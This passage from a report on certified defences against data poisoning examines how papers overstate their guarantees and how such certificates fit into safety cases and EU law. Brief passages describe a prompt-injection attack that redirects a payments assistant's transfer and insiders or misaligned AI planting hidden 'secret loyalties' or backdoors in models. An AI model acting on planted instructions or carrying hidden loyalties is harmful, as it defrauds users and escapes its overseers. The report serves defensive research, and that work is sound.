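If the certificate covered 60% of attacks in this example, it could not make things worse even if the team always abandoned screening. If it covered 2%, a chance of about one in 70 that the team would abandon screening would be enough to make things worse. The calculation leaves out the accuracy lost by splitting the data and assumes that attackers don't switch to methods outside the certificate. Both simplifications make the certificate look better.

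So the reply that partial protection is still protection is right about broad certificates but fairly weak for very narrow ones. The surveys can't provide a value for *q*. But the narrower a certificate is, the less complacency it takes to cancel its benefit, and many certified poisoning budgets are small.

### Whether experts need the warning

Researchers could also reply that they write for technical readers, who know that every theorem has assumptions, and that explaining certificates to everyone else can wait until products use them. Cullen and colleagues answer that results spread beyond specialists to managers and customers, who may base decisions on them without understanding the details.

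Their answer would be stronger with evidence of this happening. Luck and colleagues' review suggests a better answer: specialists also miss gaps between what they proved and what users need. Most of the nine schemes either did not say when the company would see the audit data or trusted the company to behave honestly. A non-specialist would have had little chance of noticing the problem.

Another reply is that false confidence can't have done much damage if hardly anyone uses certified defences. Cullen and colleagues say that research on certification remains at a low level of technology readiness, far from a finished product. Companies also have a good reason to wait before adopting certified defences against poisoning, which run hundreds of models on every input. Any harm from false confidence is therefore probably still in the future, and Cullen and colleagues' argument is best read as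 a prediction.

They reply that clear communication will matter more as certificates become easier to use. Differential privacy illustrates the risk. Apple, Google and Uber had already deployed it, and the US Census Bureau was preparing to, when Cummings and colleagues collected 76 descriptions of it in 2019. Most of those descriptions still did not say whether an organisation would hold people's true data.

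## How papers word their guarantees

Cullen and colleagues blame researchers as well as readers for false confidence, because they think papers on certificates suggest more protection than the proofs provide. One way to test this charge of overclaiming is to read the papers.

Eight papers from 2017 to 2026 cover a fair spread of methods. Five have already come up in this report: Steinhardt and colleagues on removing outliers, Levine and Feizi on partition aggregation, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* on bound propagation, Ghitu and Wicker on language models, and Rose and Oprea on backdoors. The other three are new. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) cleans up training photographs with an image-generating model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends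 bound propagation to privacy and to the deletion of personal data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) turns a whole training run, including the attacker, into one optimisation problem.

This section covers only eight selected papers and is not a survey of the field. Four of them have Sosnin or Wicker as an author, so any habit of wording at Imperial College London counts several times.

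The table sets the boldest wording in each title or abstract against what the authors proved.

| Paper | Strong wording | What the authors bound | Where they state the limits | Missing from the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues, 2017 | "Certified defenses" | Average test loss, approximately, when an attacker adds points | Assumptions in the abstract; additions only, in the problem setting | In the best results, the defender knows the true class centres |
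| Levine and Feizi, 2020 | "General poisoning attacks" | Insertions and deletions that cannot change one prediction | Abstract, straight after the word "general" | The accuracy lost by splitting the data |
| Hong and colleagues, 2024 | "Certified yet practical" | Total change to the training images that cannot alter one prediction, with high probability | Method, evaluation and discussion | The size of the certified change; the thousands of models needed |
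| *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, 2024 | "Unbounded manipulations" | The range of parameters that training can reach | Threat model and method | The cap on changed samples; the need for gradient clipping |
| Sosnin and colleagues, 2025 | "Unified certification framework" | The same range | Background section | The cap on changed samples; how loose the bounds may be |
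| Sosnin and colleagues, 2026 | "Exact", "complete" | The worst result an attacker can cause in one training run | Introduction, numbered assumptions and experiments | The fixed seed and data order; linear models only |
| Ghitu and Wicker, 2026 | "Certified deployment" | Changes to fine-tuning or preference data needed to alter or steer an answer | Threat model and impact statement | Attacks through prompts; the budget behind one of the two headline figures |
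| Rose and Oprea, 2026 | "General framework" | Combined changes to training samples and input that cannot alter one prediction, with high probability | Abstract and threat model | The attacker cannot insert or delete samples |

### "General"

Levine and Feizi use "general poisoning attacks" to mean attacks that insert or delete any samples, up to a limited number. The word "general" distinguishes these from attacks that only flip labels. It covers every way of changing a sample, since an edit amounts to a deletion and an insertion. To readers outside the field, a defence against general poisoning attacks sounds like a defence against every poisoning attack, but for the median photograph the limit is nine insertions or deletions.

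Rose and Oprea instead use "general" to describe their framework. It is general because one procedure computes the certificate for many combinations of limits on the attacker and many kinds of random noise, whereas earlier methods needed a new derivation for each.

The two meanings of "general" differ on whether the attacker can insert samples, which is an easy way to poison a spam filter. A spammer can do it by sending new messages to his own account and marking them "not spam". Levine and Feizi's general attacker is allowed to do this, but Rose and Oprea's can only replace existing samples. Sosnin and colleagues conclude their 2026 paper with a claim about "general data poisoning threat models", but their attacker can't insert samples either. Someone choosing a defence for a spam filter could see "general" in all three papers and not notice that two of them don't cover this attack.

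### "Unbounded"

In these papers, even an "unbounded" attacker can add or remove only a limited number of training samples. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* defines two attackers. The bounded one may alter up to *n* samples, each by no more than a set amount. The unbounded one may add or remove up to *n* samples, and the added samples can have any content. If *n* is 50, a bounded attacker might change a few words in each of 50 emails, while an unbounded one could add 50 emails written from scratch.

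Sosnin and colleagues add a further restriction in 2026. Their unbounded attacker may replace samples with arbitrary points, but only inside a region that the defender fixes in advance, because otherwise the optimisation problem would have no limits. This restriction may not rule out any attacks. If a spam filter records only whether certain words appear in each email, every possible email already lies inside a bounded region. If email length is also a feature, the defender has to choose a maximum and reduce longer values to it before training.

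The 2024 abstract promises guarantees "without modifying the model or learning algorithm" for both bounded and unbounded manipulations, but the method section shows that the guarantee for unbounded manipulations requires a small change to the learning algorithm. The defender has to clip gradients, which caps how far any one sample can move the model's parameters. Otherwise, an attacker who can write anything into a sample could push the parameters arbitrarily far in a single training step, and there would be no finite range of parameters to compute. Training with differential privacy already clips each sample's gradient, but ordinary training usually doesn't.

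### "Exact"

Bound propagation is sound but incomplete, meaning it may fail to certify something true. Sosnin and colleagues wanted a method that was both sound and complete, which they call "exact".

They give every training sample a switch that records whether the attacker has poisoned it, and allow at most *n* switches to be on. They then write each step of training as a set of equations, from the first prediction to the last parameter update. Finally, they use an optimisation solver to maximise the attacker's goal, such as the number of mistakes on a test set.

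The solver tracks the damage done by the worst attack it has found so far and a proven upper bound on the damage any attack can do. If that attack causes 12 mistakes and the bound is 30, the true worst case is between 12 and 30. If the two numbers meet at 15, the worst case is exactly 15, and the solver has found an attack that causes it. If time runs out first, the bound is still a valid certificate, but it may be much too pessimistic.

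The answer is exact only under the assumptions that the authors list:

- The starting parameters and the order of the training data are fixed, so the certificate applies to one random seed.
- The attacker knows everything about the training run but can influence only the data, within the stated limits.
- A poisoned sample takes the same place in the training order as the sample it replaces.

An email provider that wants to know whether poisoning could have changed its current filter needs an answer only for the seed it used. It would need a new certificate after retraining, and it couldn't conclude that the training method resists poisoning in general. The fixed order is a bigger restriction than the fixed seed, because an inserted sample would push later samples into different batches. Levine and Feizi also fix their seeds, but their hashing and sorting let them cover insertions.

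Sosnin and colleagues begin their abstract by promising guarantees for "neural network training", but every experiment trains a single linear layer, which amounts to a support vector machine or a linear regression. The training sets contain 80 flowers, 320 diabetes patients and 100 artificial points. Given an hour per problem, the solver found the exact answer for up to five flipped labels among the 100 points, but only an upper bound for six or more. Sosnin and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and write "small, linear models" in their introduction, but only "small models" in the abstract.

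"Exact" also refers to the equations, not the computer's arithmetic. The solver stops when its two numbers agree to within a default tolerance, and it rounds as it calculates. Jin and colleagues exploited rounding to make a verifier built on an optimisation solver certify images wrongly.

There was still good reason to want exactness, because existing incomplete methods, including the group's own earlier ones, certified 0% accuracy in every one of these tests. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, in which each poisoned sample is a larger share of the whole. A certificate can therefore be sound but useless, and a reader can't tell this from the words "certified" or "sound".

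### "Certified"

The word "certified" has changed meaning. Steinhardt and colleagues use it for a bound on average loss over all test data, while most later researchers use it for a guarantee about one prediction. Levine and Feizi explain the difference in a footnote, which someone comparing only titles would miss.

The 2017 bound is also approximate. If its assumption about test error or its assumption about outliers fails, the true loss can exceed the certified figure. Steinhardt and colleagues state both assumptions in the abstract. In their discussion, they stress that the bounds are for judging defences at the design stage and don't guarantee a deployed system's performance, because computing them requires clean data that a real defender wouldn't have. The bounds don't apply to models with non-convex losses, so they don't cover training a whole neural network.

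But the same abstract reports that two image datasets are resilient "even under a simple defense". That defence relies on knowing the true centre of each class, and the paper says such defences cannot be implemented in practice. With centres estimated from the data, the authors could still certify both datasets against up to 5% added poisoned data, but not against 30%. The abstract mentions neither the reliance on true centres nor the percentage of poisoned data.

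In their 2025 paper, Sosnin and colleagues try to settle the vocabulary by reserving "verification" for methods that are sound and complete, and "certification" for methods that are sound but incomplete. By that definition, the approximate bounds of 2017 aren't certificates, because they aren't sound. The definition also makes "exact certification" a contradiction, yet Sosnin and colleagues used the phrase in a title about three months later. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "certified" what an author has proved, even when the papers share a first author.

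### A certificate for one system and test results for another

Hong and colleagues defend against clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker makes tiny changes to training images and leaves their labels correct. The defender adds random noise to every training image, removes it with a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise), and trains on the result. The attacker's changes tend to disappear along with the noise.

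To get a certificate, the defender has to repeat this many times with fresh noise, take a vote among the resulting models, and calculate from the winner's share how much the training images could change without changing the winner. Hong and colleagues recommend more than 1,000 repetitions, and trained 10,000 models on CIFAR-10. Each took only 15 seconds to train, but accuracy without an attack fell from 92% to 58% as the noise increased.

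The abstract describes a certified defence that cuts the success of seven known attacks to 0–16% "with only a negligible drop in the test time accuracy". The abstract makes fairly clear that these are test results, but they don't come from the thousands of models that a certificate needs. When Hong and colleagues trained models from scratch, they used an ensemble of four, which is too few for a certificate at the usual 0.1% failure probability. Even if all four agree, the standard formula shows only that the winner's true share of votes is at least 18%, and a certificate needs more than 50%. The defender would need at least ten models, all agreeing, to certify any change, and with ten the certified amount would be close to zero.

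The negligible drop in accuracy has a similar problem, because it holds when the defender fine-tunes an existing model but not when the defender trains from scratch. In one fine-tuning test, the weakest noise cut an attack's success rate from 100% to between 0% and 4%, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Training from scratch with the same noise lowered accuracy from about 92% to 86%. Two attacks in that setting then succeeded 9% and 17% of the time if the attacker had to keep the change to each pixel small, and 54% and 67% of the time if the limit was on the total change to each image. The 67% was higher than with no defence. Stronger noise reduced the 54% and 67% to 10% and 20% but cut accuracy to 72%. In these tests, training from scratch never achieved both the low success rates in the abstract and the negligible loss of accuracy.

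Hong and colleagues also contradict themselves about backdoors, which account for three of the seven attacks. In the introduction, they describe the guarantee as extending to inputs that carry a trigger, but in the evaluation they write that the certificate doesn't hold for backdoors, because the attacker has also altered the test input.

They are much more candid in their discussion than in their abstract. They call their guarantee "weak", point out that current attacks fail even at levels of change where they can't certify anything, and write that they can solve the accuracy problem "as long as we do not need certified robustness". So the defence may well work against today's attacks, but the evidence for this is that those attacks fail, not that the defence has a certificate.

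### Claims about deployment

From Levine and Feizi's abstract alone, a reader can learn what the attacker may do and roughly how little of it the defence can withstand. They explain what a certificate is, define a general attack when they first mention it, and state that the definition includes edited images and labels. They then give the results in the same units, including the unimpressive nine insertions for CIFAR-10. Their conclusion is looser, claiming a defence against "a broadly defined class" of attacks without any numbers, but readers have already seen those in the abstract.

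Ghitu and Wicker end their abstract by claiming that their contributions "enable certified deployment of language models in security-critical applications". Their example is an assistant that helps a financial services worker and proposes a money transfer to a client. The software marks parts of the answer in blue or green to show how many training examples an attacker would need to change to alter them. It marks weakly protected details in red so that the worker can check them by hand.

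The marks do not measure resistance to attacks through the prompt. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in a document that the assistant reads, and it causes every model in the ensemble to send the money to his account. The vote would be unanimous, so the certified budget would be as large as possible and the transfer would appear in green. The certificate would still be valid, because no small change to the training data would have altered the answer. In their impact statement, near the end of the paper, Ghitu and Wicker list test-time evasion, prompt-based attacks and triggered backdoors as open challenges, and they describe the work as a step towards secure language generation, not a complete solution.

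On backdoors they may be too modest, since a large enough budget does cover the poisoning that planted the backdoor.

Ghitu and Wicker also give the two main figures in their abstract without context. In one sentence, they report certifying tool calls against changes to 0.5% of the dataset and stable answers of eight tokens. The 0.5% is a median over test requests, and it holds for insertions and deletions but not for edits, although they write "modify". The eight tokens hold against a single changed example, but the abstract doesn't state this limit, so a reader would naturally assume that the 0.5% applies to them too.

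The 2024 abstract on gradient-based training includes a milder claim of this kind, about tests on datasets from medical imaging and autonomous driving. The claim is accurate, but a hurried reader might think a self-driving car had been certified. Of the eight papers, only the one by Steinhardt and colleagues contains an explicit warning against treating the bounds as a guarantee for a deployed system.

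### The authors' side

Researchers have reasonable answers to much of this. A title has room for about ten words, so it can't list every restriction. The technical terms also have definite meanings for the papers' intended readers. A specialist who reads "unbounded" takes it to describe the size of each change and looks for the cap on the number of samples. In Ghitu and Wicker's paper, the cap comes two sentences later.

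All eight papers also state their limits openly. Each defines an attacker with restricted powers, usually in a dedicated section. Sosnin and colleagues (2026) number their assumptions, and Rose and Oprea explicitly rule out insertions and deletions. Scientists expect to read past the first page of a paper before relying on its result. It would be odd to blame Hong and colleagues for overclaiming without crediting them for calling their own guarantee weak.

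A title may be too short to state the scope of a guarantee, but an abstract has room for it. Levine and Feizi define a general attack in sixteen words, and Ghitu and Wicker could have limited their claim about deployment to poisoning of the fine-tuning data in about eight. The field's shared vocabulary doesn't help some of the people a claim about deployment is meant for, such as the managers and engineers who would deploy the system. Surveys on differential privacy suggest that readers like these often misjudge the scope of a formal guarantee.

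### False statements and misleading impressions

The papers do fairly well at avoiding false statements, though an abstract can be accurate and still mislead. None of them claims protection against every attack, and none has an abstract that contradicts its theorems.

A few sentences in these papers are wrong or nearly so. Hong and colleagues' introduction extends the certificate to triggered inputs, but their evaluation contradicts this, and their abstract combines two results that occur together only in fine-tuning. The 2024 paper claims to leave the learning algorithm unmodified, but for unbounded attackers this is true only if training already clips each sample's gradient. Ghitu and Wicker's "modify up to 0.5%" is about twice what their definition supports. In each case the correct information is elsewhere in the same paper, so these look like summarising errors rather than attempts to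 deceive.

The abstracts do less well on the second question, and some do worse than others. Levine and Feizi's would give a newcomer a correct idea of the guarantee, but not of how much accuracy the model loses to get it. The 2025 abstract by Sosnin and colleagues offers little more than a way of analysing models, so there isn't much to misunderstand. Rose and Oprea's lists the limits on the attacker, but most readers wouldn't realise from it that the attacker can't add samples. A reader of the 2026 abstract by Sosnin and colleagues would expect exact results for at least a small neural network.

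The abstracts by Hong and colleagues and by Ghitu and Wicker are the most likely to mislead, because they are about practical use. An engineer who read the first could train one model on cleaned-up images and believe that it was certified. A bank that read the second could conclude that a certified assistant was safe to put in charge of payments, with the slow responses that Ghitu and Wicker acknowledge as the only drawback.

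Cullen and colleagues are therefore partly right to put much of the blame on the word "certified". But a bigger problem in these papers is that the abstracts omit how many samples the attacker may change, which data the proof covers, and whether the system tested had a certificate at all.

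## What a certificate can support in a safety case

A bank deciding whether to let a certified assistant make payments needs to know whether the whole system is safe enough, and a certificate provides only part of the evidence. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation make such decisions using a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. By writing one, the bank would see how much of its argument depends on the certificate.

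### How a safety case works

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain how safety cases could apply to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A safety case starts from an objective, such as keeping the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people below one in ten million a year. The developer argues that the system meets it and gives evidence for each step. The developer also states the conditions under which the argument holds and the changes, such as further training, that would require a new case. Reviewers should treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

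Buhl and colleagues list formal proofs as evidence, along with tests, expert judgement and records of procedures. They add that evidence rarely makes a claim certain.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example whose main claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It splits this into claims about conventional and novel cyberattacks, then splits the conventional attacks into scenarios. In one scenario, the model helps someone without technical skills find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Nobody can test that directly, so the paper substitutes a claim that the model scores below a set threshold on a series of hacking exercises, and uses the test results as evidence for it.

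Each step depends on an assumption, which Goemans and colleagues call a side-claim. Splitting a claim assumes the parts cover everything, and substituting a test assumes the test resembles real life. They also record defeaters, reasons the evidence might not support a claim. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose exercises the model does badly on.

A theorem can form part of a safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a system trained by having AI models argue with each other. In theory, if training reaches an approximate equilibrium and human judges reliably reward correct answers, the system will make mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. The developer must also show that training did reach an equilibrium, that the error rate won't drift upwards after deployment, and that a system with that error rate can't cause unacceptable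 harm.

### Criticism from safety engineers

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Some safety-case specialists think AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method.

The main objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) is that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on the moment of deployment. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests before release are only one step. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, tend to argue that a system is safe because they looked for dangerous behaviour just before release and found none.

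Feakins and colleagues also criticise how researchers build the arguments. In Goemans and colleagues' template, the evidence against novel cyberattacks consists of plans to monitor for them, revise the safety case and take the model offline. Feakins and colleagues complain that the template links this evidence directly to the claim about novel cyberattacks, with no argument to explain why it is enough. They also find the choice of hazards inconsistent. Some researchers count only harms that reach billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, which makes it unclear whether a badly specified goal is a hazard before it has caused that much damage.

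The critics worry most about what they call "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made. Habli and colleagues write that the review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan highlighted this risk. They also concede that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Buhl and colleagues say much the same, though they report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective. Habli is an author of both critical papers, so they represent one school's view.

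Partition aggregation answers the deployment objection better than a test of a finished model would, because the defender has to build it into training and the protection comes from the design. Feakins and colleagues are also concerned that formal methods will struggle with the complexity of large neural networks. Partition aggregation partly avoids this concern because its voting theorem treats each network as a black box. The concern applies more to bound propagation and to Sosnin and colleagues' exact method.

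But a certificate can easily lead to paper safety, because a reviewer who can't follow the proof may be reluctant to question a precise mathematical result. The best protection is to list the claims that the proof doesn't support.

### A payments assistant

Suppose a bank builds an assistant for its business customers. A customer forwards an invoice, the assistant picks one of the customer's saved payees, and the bank's software sends the money. The bank has fine-tuned 500 copies of a small language model on separate parts of its payment records, and the copies vote on the payee. The bank wants to defend the claim that no outsider can use data poisoning to make the assistant send money to the wrong account.

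A dishonest supplier who is already on many customers' lists would profit if the assistant mistook a competitor's invoices for his. He could open customer accounts, submit invoices resembling the competitor's and choose himself as the payee each time. If the bank trains on those records, some of the 500 models may learn to associate the competitor's invoices with him.

The bank made certification easier by having the assistant choose from a list. If the assistant had to write out a British sort code and account number instead, the certificate would need to cover 14 digits in a row, and Ghitu and Wicker found long stretches of generated text hard to certify.

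The bank also sets a rule. The software pays automatically only if the certified budget for that payment is at least 100 insertions or deletions, which requires the winning payee to lead by 201 votes. Any other payment goes to an employee. The bank's claim then depends on these smaller ones:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| No 100 insertions or deletions could have changed the payee | The theorem and the vote count | A mistake in the proof |
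| Outsiders changed at most 100 training records | Identity checks, a limit on records per customer, logs | One person controls many accounts |
| No outsider poisoned the system by another route | Checks on where the original model came from | Poison in text that all 500 models learned from |
| The assistant never pays automatically without a large enough budget | Tests of the code that enforces the rule | Employees approve the remaining payments without looking |
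| The software matches the theorem | Code review; retraining after adding one record | The models share something that one record can change |

The certificate supports only the first row. The bank needs security staff, auditors and software engineers for the others.

To show that an outsider stayed within the budget of 100 insertions, the bank might train on no more than ten records from each customer. An attacker would then need at least 11 accounts to exceed it. The bank already checks its customers' identities, so it has some basis for judging how hard that would be. The operator of a spam filter that accepts reports from anyone with an email address has much less basis for that judgment.

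The claim about other routes is harder to defend because it covers everything the bank didn't think of. Goemans and colleagues' template has a similar weakness. It divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, which covers every attack only because the novel category includes everything that nobody can list or test. Likewise, any poisoning either changed the bank's payment records or did something else, and most of the uncertainty is about the second possibility.

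A team could easily get the claim about individual payments wrong by quoting a median budget from a test set. This is a substitution of the kind Goemans and colleagues describe, and it depends on the side-claim that the test payments resemble the ones an attacker would target. They may not, because the attacker can look for payments on which the models are divided. The bank's rule avoids the problem because the software calculates the budget for each real payment from the models' votes on it. The bank then relies on its employees to review payments with close votes, and if they receive hundreds a day, they may start approving them without checking.

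None of these claims shows that the assistant picks the right payee when nobody has attacked it. The bank would need a separate claim about accuracy, supported by ordinary testing.

The bank should also start a new safety case each time it retrains the model. The software can recalculate the budgets straight away, but the bank needs fresh evidence about how many of the new records outsiders could have influenced.

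### The chance of a successful attack

Suppose an outsider's poisoning attack on a certified payment succeeds, and the software matches the theorem. If the attacker changed no more than 100 of the bank's records, the theorem rules out those changes as a sufficient cause, so he must have relied at least partly on another route. Otherwise, he exceeded the budget. The chance of success therefore has an upper limit:

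P(attack succeeds) ≤ P(budget exceeded) + P(another route succeeds)

The two events don't have to be independent, because adding their probabilities can only overestimate the chance that at least one happens.

As an illustration, suppose the bank puts the chance that an outsider exceeds the budget in a given year at 2%, and the chance that another route succeeds at 5%. A successful attack that year then has a probability of at most 7%. The table shows what happens if the bank improves one part of its defence:

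| Situation | Budget exceeded | Another route succeeds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| Much larger budget | 0.5% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Other routes half as likely to succeed | 2% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Unlimited budget | 0% | 5% | 5% |

Cutting the probability that an attacker exceeds the budget to a quarter lowers the limit by only 1.5 percentage points, and no certificate of this kind could bring it below 5%. To require a budget of 200, the bank would also have to demand a lead of 401 votes out of 500, which might send far more payments to employees. Checking the original language model more thoroughly might cost less and achieve more.

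Even the 5.5% may be too low. An attacker who learns that he needs 201 records instead of 101 may try another route, which would raise the 5%. The bank also has to allow for software mistakes. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the code doesn't match the theorem, the limit at the starting point becomes 8%. Payments that employees approve need their own estimate.

In other respects the limit is pessimistic, because an attack that exceeds the budget can still fail. If the bank believed that only half of such attacks would work, it could replace the 2% with 1%, but it would need experiments to support that belief.

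Suppose the bank used an uncertified assistant with the same data controls. It would also have to estimate the chance that an attacker succeeds with 100 changes or fewer. If that were 4%, the limit would be 11%. The certificate removes the 4%, so how much it helps depends on how likely such small attacks were without it. It removes very little if hardly anyone would try to poison the bank's records, but it may remove the largest risk in the calculation if a few dozen fake invoices could fool an ordinary model.

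The bank still has to decide whether 7% is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues describe a common approach in which some risks are too high to accept, some are low enough to ignore, and those in between must be made as low as reasonably practicable. A 7% chance a year of misdirecting one small payment might fall in the middle, particularly if the bank can reverse it. The same chance of losing a customer's entire balance would surely be too high.

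### Where the probabilities could come from

The theorem does not cover who might attack, how many accounts they control or how determined they are, so neither the 2% nor the 5% can be derived from it. Certificates based on random sampling do come with a failure probability, but a reader could easily mistake it for the chance of a successful attack.

The bank could base its estimate for the budget on its fraud records, which show how often one person has opened many accounts. It could also hire testers to slip as many harmless marked records as possible into the training data. If they managed 30 in a month, a budget of 100 would look small for a system that trains on a year of records. For the other routes, the bank would have to rely on security audits, reports of attacks elsewhere and expert judgement. These estimates would be rough, because nobody has seen enough real attacks of this kind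 to know how common they are.

Goemans and colleagues are cautious about such numbers. They chose a qualitative objective because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate quantitative thresholds for frontier AI, and numbers would suggest more rigour than exists. They also note that they treat each claim as either true or false, whereas a real developer would be more confident in some claims than in others. They suggest assigning a probability to each claim and carrying these probabilities through the argument.

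If the bank's board read "7%" without the assumptions behind it, it would be making the same mistake as someone who reads "certified" without the threat model. The comparison between the rows is more reliable than any single figure. If the bank is fairly sure that other routes are the bigger danger, it should work on those before enlarging the budget, whether the true figures are 2% and 5% or 0.2% and 0.5%.

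### Insiders who tamper with training

The bank's claim covers outsiders only. Instead of opening 11 accounts, an employee with access to the training system could change the script that prepares the data so that all 500 parts receive poisoned records, which might take him no longer than adding a single record. The budget measures how much data an attacker has to change, which may have little to do with how hard the attack is for an insider. He could also leave the data alone and alter the code that counts the votes.

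Such attacks could matter far more at a company that develops frontier AI. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers attackers who give a model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden aim of advancing someone's interests. The attacker might be an employee, a foreign government with skilled hackers or a misaligned AI system. The model could pursue the aim all the time or only after receiving a password. The author thinks this could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a disloyal model could then help train its successors and pass the loyalty on. The paper is a rough research note, and its author admits to limited confidence in its conclusions.

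The note distinguishes three levels of security. Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audits each model for hidden behaviour, and keeps tamper-proof records of all its training data. Plan B leaves out the records, and Plan C includes only the audits. The author suspects that frontier companies are currently at Plan C.

A certificate would be almost irrelevant under Plan C. The easiest attack is probably to replace the deployed model with one the attacker has trained to be disloyal, which involves no poisoning. The company's certificate would then be valid only for a model no longer in use. Under Plan B, an insider can add data that nobody records, so the company cannot argue that he stayed within a poisoning budget.

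Certificates become more useful under Plan A, because the company can count how much data came from each source. Forethought raises the concern that poison may look innocent, such as data an attacker makes with the help of a partly trained copy of the model. A filter that looks for suspicious content might miss this data, but a voting certificate covers an example whether or not it looks suspicious. The company would still need to keep the number of such examples small, and one source can supply enormous quantities of AI-generated data.

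Even then, the available certificates don't fit the threat. Partition aggregation would require the company either to replace its frontier model with a vote among many smaller ones or to certify only the fine-tuning. The second option means trusting the shared original model, which is where an insider might prefer to plant the loyalty. A pointwise certificate also covers only one answer at a time, while a model that pursues a hidden aim all the time could spread the harm over thousands of answers, each harmless by itself.

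The Forethought note doesn't mention certificates. It recommends that one team try to plant a hidden behaviour while another tries to detect it, with each side improving its methods in turn. This kind of contest, which certificates were meant to end, can test parts of the system that no theorem covers.

### Published safety cases

No published safety case or system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) appears to rely on a poisoning certificate. Goemans and colleagues' template relies on capability tests, and the theory in the debate sketch is about training models through debate.

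The most prominent recent text is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). It proposes requiring companies to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

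The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's training guidelines include cleaning datasets with AI agents and manual checks, sealing off training environments, live monitoring, and keeping tamper-proof records of what the agents did. The guidelines do not cover deployment. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a training run, and that a company should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including the data it generated for other models. Neither article mentions poisoning certificates.

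In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and described several layers of protection meant to keep it from depending on any one of them.

Some of these measures would help support the claims that a certificate can't. Tracing data from a misaligned model would show how many examples it had contributed to another model's training set, and a certified budget has to exceed that number. The measures are also useful without a certificate. A company that doesn't know where its data came from gains little from having one.

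Cost is an obvious reason no developer has used a certificate this way. A bank, a hospital or an email provider with a narrower task could probably use one sooner.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, explicitly covers data poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data, attacks on pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make the model err.

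This probably wouldn't apply to the payments assistant, because the Act doesn't list making payments as a high-risk use. It does list judging whether a person is creditworthy, so a lender that uses AI to assess loan applications would have to comply.

The lender doesn't have to yet. The National Law Review reported that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including credit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

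A poisoning certificate alone would not satisfy Article 15. It can limit the effect of a small attack, but it doesn't detect one or help the lender respond. If the lender fine-tuned a pre-trained model, the certificate would leave out the pre-trained component, which the article covers separately. Splitting the data might also make the credit decisions less accurate, and the article also requires accuracy.

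The lender doesn't need a certificate either. Article 15 doesn't require a proof or set a minimum poisoning budget, and the words "where appropriate" leave room for judgement. A lender could comply by controlling who can add training records and by testing for poisoning, and could offer a certificate as additional evidence.

Article 10 of the Act may matter just as much. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their training data properly, including its collection and origin. A lender that keeps good records to comply will already have much of the evidence it needs to argue that an outsider stayed within a certified budget.

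## Stating what a certificate leaves out

The bank that built the payments assistant could list the gaps in its certificate because its own engineers designed the system, but a firm that buys a certified classifier knows only what the seller tells it. Cullen and colleagues want researchers to present certificates as "constrained assurances tied to specific threat models, perturbation bounds, and data distributions", so that nobody mistakes them for blanket protection.

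A poisoning certificate's perturbation bound is its certified budget. The data distribution matters because a median budget describes only the test set used to measure it. A classifier with a median budget of five on CIFAR-10 might have a median of zero on security camera stills, because the models in its ensemble would disagree more often about unfamiliar pictures. A seller who quotes a summary figure therefore has to name the test data too.

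Cullen and colleagues also point out that users learn little from a certificate's number alone. In evasion, a certified distance of 2 might include every other sample in the dataset, or none of them.

### Four limits in place of one number

A buyer would learn more from the four limits Rose and Oprea set on the attacker, which cover the number of training samples changed, their features, their labels and the test input. The proof holds for a set of combinations of these limits, which they call the robustness region.

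One defence trains thousands of models. Each learns from a small random selection of the training images, called a bag, with random noise added to every pixel. The test image also receives noise, and the models vote on its label. A poisoned image can affect a model only if it lands in that model's bag, and the noise then hides some of the attacker's changes.

Suppose there are 60,000 training images and 100 in each bag, and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.5 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. For some test image, 90% of models vote for the winner and 5% for the runner-up. An attack can lower the winner's share by at most some amount τ and raise the runner-up's by at most τ, so the output is safe while 2τ is below 85 percentage points. If the attacker moves each changed image by at most ε, the method gives

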